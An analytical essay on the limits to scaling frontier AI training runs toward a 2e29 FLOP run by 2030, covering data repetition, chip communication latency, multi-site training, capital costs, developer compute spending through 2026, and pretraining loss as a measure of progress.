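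Researchers now understand somewhat better how sparsity affects a model's data needs, and the direction of the effect looks solid. *Parameters vs FLOPs* (2025) and *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) both report that the best number of active parameters falls as models become sparser. The size of the effect is less certain. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) finds that tokens per active parameter rise with the number of experts, but more slowly at larger compute budgets, so ratios from small experiments may overstate the data needed at 2e29 FLOP. Nesov's figures also describe the optimal amount of data for a sparse model. A sparse model trained on less may still beat a dense model trained on the same data.

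Nesov thought repetition would cover much of the gap in 2026 but not in 2028, when a developer with 100 trillion good tokens would have to use them 14 times. A reader replied that even this might be optimistic, because the experiments on repetition used less than a trillion tokens. The reader added that a dataset of 40 trillion tokens may already contain many explanations of the same things. Nobody seems to have tested repetition at the relevant scale.

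### Why adding chips stops helping

Repeated passes also take time, which leads to the second limit. Each training step processes a batch of tokens, calculates how the model's parameters should change, and updates them. The next step can't begin until that update is finished. Within a step, the model's layers also have to run in order, because each uses the output of the one before.

Chips can share the work within a training step. But as a developer adds chips, each chip's share of the arithmetic shrinks faster than the amount of data it has to move. Multiplying two square matrices with d rows takes about 2d³ operations and about 3d² reads and writes of memory, so halving d cuts the arithmetic to an eighth but the data movement only to a quarter. Eventually the chips spend more time moving data than calculating. Adding chips also cannot reduce communication time below the latency, which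 is the time that even the smallest message between chips takes.

Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* works through an example with 120 layers, batches of 4 million tokens, and 9 microseconds for each exchange between chips. The chips exchange results four times per layer, so a training step takes at least 4 × 120 × 9 microseconds, or about 4 milliseconds. Roughly 1.8 billion such steps fit in three months, which limits the run to 7 quadrillion tokens and about 2e31 FLOP, no matter how many chips are added.

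That is a hundred times the 2030 target, and the run would need about 15 times the text on the indexed web. Epoch AI's main study reached a similar conclusion with larger batches, slower connections and runs of up to nine months, so latency looked like the most distant of its four limits.

Efficiency starts to fall much sooner. In *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) modeled how a run spreads over chips of the H100's generation. They found that in a three-month run, the chips begin to sit idle at about 1e28 FLOP, a twentieth of the target. Epoch AI's estimate covers only latency, so its comfortable margin is a bit misleading. Epoch acknowledged in a footnote to its main study that on current hardware, memory traffic would probably limit training before latency does. A developer could still train past 1e28 FLOP, but would need more chips and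 power for the same result, and those are the inputs with the least to spare.

Larger batches are the most promising way around this limit, since they reduce the number of training steps. But beyond the critical batch size, adding more tokens to a batch helps little. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed that this size grows with the cube root of the model's size. A study by Zhang and colleagues, published days before theirs, found faster growth. Under that assumption, efficiency starts to fall at about 3e30 FLOP, well above the 2030 target. By Zhang's formula, a run on 800 trillion tokens could use batches of about 180 million tokens, three times what GPT-4 reportedly used. The 2030 target is therefore either well inside the efficient range or well outside it, depending on how the critical batch size grows, which the leading companies probably know but haven't published.

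Developers who are short of data have less room to use this remedy. According to *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026), the best recipe for training on repeated data can require too many sequential steps to finish on a realistic schedule. Eight passes over 100 trillion tokens take as many steps as one pass over 800 trillion at the same batch size.

Bengio cites estimates that limits on communication will rule out training runs 10,000 to 10 million times larger than GPT-4's, but the same section calls a run 10,000 times larger feasible by 2030. The low end also matches neither study. Epoch AI's latency range starts at 150,000 times GPT-4, while Erdil and Schneider-Joseph find that efficiency starts to fall at about 500 times. Bengio presumably means that the limit lies somewhere between 10,000 and 10 million times, in which case the projection holds unless the limit is at the very bottom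 of that range. He adds that new techniques or simple workarounds may allow much larger runs.

### Training across several sites

Power shortages lead developers to spread a training run over several data centers, which slows the exchange of updates. Light takes 55 milliseconds to travel around an 11,000 km fiber loop connecting the main American data center hubs, and the sites need two trips to combine their updates. Epoch AI calculated that if this delay were the only limit, a 300-day run could still reach 6e31 FLOP, because the sites have to exchange updates only once per batch.

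The volume of data is the harder part. The model at the target scale has 40 trillion parameters, and the sites would have to combine their updates about 13 million times if each batch held 60 million tokens. Each exchange would take more than 12 seconds over a single top-end network switch from 2024, and all of them would take more than five years. Epoch AI expected links of 4 to 20 petabits a second by 2030, roughly 80 to 400 times faster than that switch. At the low end of that range, the exchanges would take about six weeks in total. The cables look affordable next to hardware costing $200 billion. A 6,000 km transatlantic cable with a twentieth of the low-end capacity cost $165 million, though prices on land may differ.

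The case for training across multiple sites rests more on calculations than on direct evidence. When Epoch AI judged in September 2025 that training was likely to spread across sites, its main example was still Google's Gemini Ultra, from 2023, and Google hasn't disclosed how far apart the data centers used were. The shift to synthetic data and reinforcement learning should make multi-site training easier, because much of the compute then goes into generating answers, which a data center can do for long stretches without waiting for the others.

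## Investment and the growth of training runs since the report

The 2025 International AI Safety Report named capital as a possible limit but gave no figure for it. Chip prices and the cost of recent data centers are enough to make a rough estimate.

### What a 2030 training run would cost

A 2e29 FLOP training run needs about 20 million H100-equivalents for five months. At $30,000 each, the price of an H100 in 2024, the chips would cost $600 billion. If computation per dollar doubles every two years, the same computing power would cost $75 billion by 2030, an eighth as much.

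That covers only the chips. Networking, cooling, buildings and power equipment add a lot. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of Amazon's New Carlisle site at $35 billion for the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s, which is $50,000 per H100-equivalent with everything included. At that rate, 20 million H100-equivalents would cost $1 trillion today. If that cost halved every two years, it would be $250 billion in 2030, not far from Epoch AI's 2024 estimate of $200 billion for the hardware. Buildings and transformers probably won't get cheaper that fast, so $250 billion is on the optimistic side.

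The cluster would outlast the run, though. If it works for four years, five months of training uses up about a tenth of its value, which is roughly $25 billion at the 2030 price or $100 billion at today's. Electricity, staff, failed attempts and preparatory experiments are extra. Somebody has to find profitable work for the chips during the other 43 months, so whether a developer can raise the capital depends mostly on how much revenue investors expect.

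### How long budgets can keep multiplying

Anthropic paid almost $10 billion for computing power and infrastructure between July and September 2026, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. That is a rate of close to $40 billion a year, up from $433 million in 2023. OpenAI's compute spending is growing about 3x a year.

Anthropic has also committed to spending about $895 billion in the future, mostly on computing and infrastructure, according to a November securities filing cited in Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). That equals about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter level of $17 billion, so the commitments make sense only if revenue multiplies. Revenue growth slowed from 144% to 47% a quarter, but the slower rate would still more than quadruple revenue in a year.

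Investors became less sure of this in the autumn. An index of chip stocks lost a quarter of its value in October and November, and Reuters, in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026), reported worries about financing and the returns on AI spending. Developers use outside money to build ahead of their revenue, so a long slump would hurt them. The spending figures end in September, too early to show any effect of the decline.

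Growth in training compute could slow even without a crash, because the growth in spending that has contributed most to it can't continue for long. Training compute has grown 4x a year because spending on runs grew about 2.5x, chips gave about 1.4x more computation per dollar, and runs got somewhat longer. If Anthropic's compute bill kept growing 4x a year, it would reach $160 billion in late 2027, $640 billion in late 2028 and $2.6 trillion in late 2029. With flat budgets and no further lengthening of runs, compute would grow only 1.4x a year, and a hundredfold increase would take 13 years instead of a little over three. Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* makes this argument, and estimates of when the slowdown starts range from about 2027 to 2029.

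Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, by contrast, argued that AI companies' revenue was growing fast enough to pay for the more than $100 billion of investment that the trend would require by 2030. A year later, the revenue figures look more favorable to that argument than most people would have guessed.

Both arguments are compatible with a 2e29 FLOP run by 2030. Spread over four years, the cluster would cost about $60 billion a year at the optimistic price and $250 billion a year at today's, which is one to three doublings of what Anthropic already spends. Budgets could cover this even if they stopped multiplying in 2028, but they couldn't cover another few years of fourfold growth after that.

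### The largest runs up to December 2026

The first milestone toward the report's 2030 projection was a training run of about 2e27 FLOP, or 100 times GPT-4's compute, by the end of 2026. The largest run with a public estimate is still xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI puts at about 5e26 FLOP, a quarter of the milestone.

Grok 4, released in July 2025, used an estimated 5e26 FLOP of training compute. That is 25 times as much as GPT-4 used two years and four months earlier, which matches growth of 4x a year. No larger public estimate has appeared in the 17 months since. Epoch AI still puts the growth rate at about 5x a year, but it fits that rate to models since 2020, so a recent stall would barely affect it.

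Developers rarely publish the compute they use, so outsiders cannot tell a stall in its growth from a lack of disclosure. Anthropic made an exception on 4 December 2026, when its chief architect, Sam McCandlish, wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that pushed the frontier of capabilities, took less than 1e26 FLOP to train, and often much less. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported the statement and Anthropic's other disclosures that day in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong. Several of the leading models of 2026 therefore used less than five times GPT-4's compute.

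"Most" leaves room for exceptions. Nesov, replying in the same thread, thought that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, probably used more than 1e26. He assumed 3e26 for the first Fable 5 and guessed about 1.5e27 for Anthropic's next, larger model. These are an outsider's guesses, and he had previously expected 6e27 for a 2027 frontier model (counted in 8-bit operations, which chips perform faster). In any case, that model won't arrive in time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that the company would delay pre-training its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment.

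Public evidence suggests that the largest training run is about a quarter of the projected size. OpenAI, Google or SpaceXAI may have a larger run that nobody outside the companies has been able to estimate.

### Where the computing power goes instead

A lack of money doesn't explain the gap. A 1e26 FLOP training run takes about 70 million H100-hours if the chips do 16-bit arithmetic at 40% of their peak speed. At $2 an hour, that is $140 million, or 0.4% of what Anthropic now spends on compute in a year. A 2e27 FLOP run would cost about $2.8 billion, or 7%. Epoch AI's 2024 study assumed that a developer would put 80% of its chips into its largest run, and Anthropic's share seems to be far lower.

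The first clear sign of the change came in August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5. Epoch AI estimates that it used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released that February. GPT-4.5 was a very large model trained mostly through pre-training. OpenAI had meanwhile found that reinforcement learning on a smaller model gave more improvement for the same compute. In reinforcement learning, a model generates enormous numbers of attempted answers, and each answer takes more compute if the model is bigger. Doing the same reinforcement learning on GPT-4.5 would have taken more chips and more time, so OpenAI built GPT-5 on a smaller model.

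Experiments also use chips that could go to the largest training run. According to 机器之心, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, still calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because trying out ideas, generating synthetic data and reinforcement learning all need a lot of it. A company that believes a few months of experiments will produce a better method has good reason to run them before training its big model.

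Developers also need chips to serve customers. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that demand for tokens seemed to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. Better inference hardware and software help. By Epoch AI's count, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6x in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6x. But a developer that has to turn paying users away gives up revenue with every chip it keeps for training.

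Developers can't make up for a smaller share of chips by training indefinitely, either. Epoch AI's 2024 study took about nine months as the longest useful run, and the growth rates in the Safety Report show why. A developer aiming for a fixed release date gets more FLOP by starting earlier, but it has to start with older methods and older chips. If the two together improve at a continuous rate g, a run of length L achieves something proportional to

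L × e^(−gL), which is largest when L = 1 ÷ g

With algorithms improving 3x a year and hardware 1.3x, g is ln 3 + ln 1.3, or about 1.36, and the best length for a training run is 0.73 years, just under nine months. If algorithms improve faster, at 6x a year, the top of the range in the 2026 Safety Report, the best length falls below six months. The estimate that a 2030 run would need 6 GW was based on a seven-month run, so rapid improvement in algorithms would raise the power needed for a given number of FLOP.

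The formula assumes that a developer has to finish a run with the methods it started with, which is no longer quite true. Nesov infers from OpenAI's and Anthropic's recent data that both companies keep training existing base models further, which would let them adopt some improvements, such as better data, partway through.

### Pretraining loss as another measure

If the best models no longer come from the largest runs, training compute may be the wrong thing to track. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed tracking pretraining loss instead, which measures how well a model predicts data. He argues that the varied techniques of modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to predict a huge body of data.

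He published the loss of OpenAI's base models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed set of the company's own code, which the models had not seen in training. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that came next, averaged over all tokens (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 means it typically gave the correct token a probability of about 40%. The probability was 47% for GPT-6.2 Astra, which had a loss of 0.761, and 48% for an unreleased model from November, which had a loss of 0.732.

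In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the 13 models for METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times faster. The ratio depends on the fit and could be from four to ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish report on METR's work. Ordinary scaling laws would suggest a slowdown, since each further reduction in loss takes a larger multiple of compute.

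One explanation is that pre-training research has sped up, perhaps because AI now does part of it. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) proposed a more ordinary explanation as the null hypothesis. On this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for about two years. When it solved the problem, around March 2026, it could apply two years of accumulated research at once and use the computing power that had built up in the meantime. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described the first of the new models in much the same way.

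The flat stretch before the break fits this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which was released almost three years later. Loss fell by an average of 0.057 a year from GPT-4o in May 2024 to GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, about a third of the rate since February.

Anthropic's figures, which Kaplan published in reply, show a change in the same direction. Loss for released Claude models fell from 0.313 in March 2023 to 0.250 in April 2026, or about 0.02 a year, and has since reached 0.237. An unreleased model reached 0.225 in November, so the rate since April is about twice the earlier one. The two companies use different test data, so only the trends are comparable. I think a catch-up at OpenAI plus a modest speed-up at both companies would explain all of this better than a sevenfold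 change in the pace of research.

Part of the break could also be an artifact. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects so, and OpenAI admits that its test set is small. Newer models also train on more code, which could make them look better than they are on a test made of code. This last effect is probably minor, because Ivanov measured 19 open models on web text, code and miscellaneous material in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, and the choice of text made little difference to the link between loss and capability.

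A bigger problem is that loss takes no account of reinforcement learning, as Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, stresses. Anthropic compared OpenAI's loss figures with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. These are the values that 机器之心 reports:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
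| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o, although the two models have almost the same loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. Ivanov estimates that open models gained about 7 points a year at a fixed loss, roughly half as much as the best open models gained overall.

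This may also explain why capability scores show no break in early 2026 like the one in loss. METR researchers hypothesized in December that models differ in how well they use a long output, Techkoll reports. If so, progress in using long outputs would have raised scores while loss was flat, and better prediction may account for some of the gains since.

### What efficiency can replace

Kaplan argues from Anthropic's experience that better algorithms have contributed so much that the size of a training run is now a far weaker guide to a model than its loss is. For the same reason, he thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 1e26 FLOP in one run. Lawmakers in California and New York used the same number to define a frontier model.

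If algorithms improved at the Safety Report's rate of 3x a year from the end of 2023, a 1e26 FLOP run in late 2026 would be equivalent to about 2.7e27 FLOP with 2023 methods, or 135 times GPT-4. The report projected about 2,700 times. To close that gap through efficiency alone, algorithms would have had to improve about 8x a year, which is above even the later edition's range. Nesov estimates that the new pre-training methods of 2026 improved efficiency by a factor of about three, which matches the report's annual rate. Much of the remaining progress probably came from reinforcement learning and inference, which pre-training compute does not include.

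Efficiency relieves some limits more than others. Getting 5 GW to one site and keeping millions of chips synchronized are difficulties for a single enormous run. They matter much less to a company that progresses through thousands of experiments and reinforcement learning, which it can spread over many smaller sites. Such a company still needs chips, electricity and money across all its sites, and Anthropic's bill has kept growing 4x a year even though most of its models stayed below 1e26 FLOP.

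More efficient algorithms cannot completely replace larger training runs. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many algorithmic improvements help little in small runs but more in large ones. A developer that stopped enlarging its runs would therefore gain less from its next algorithmic improvements, though Davidson expects the loss to be small when companies measure their progress every few months.
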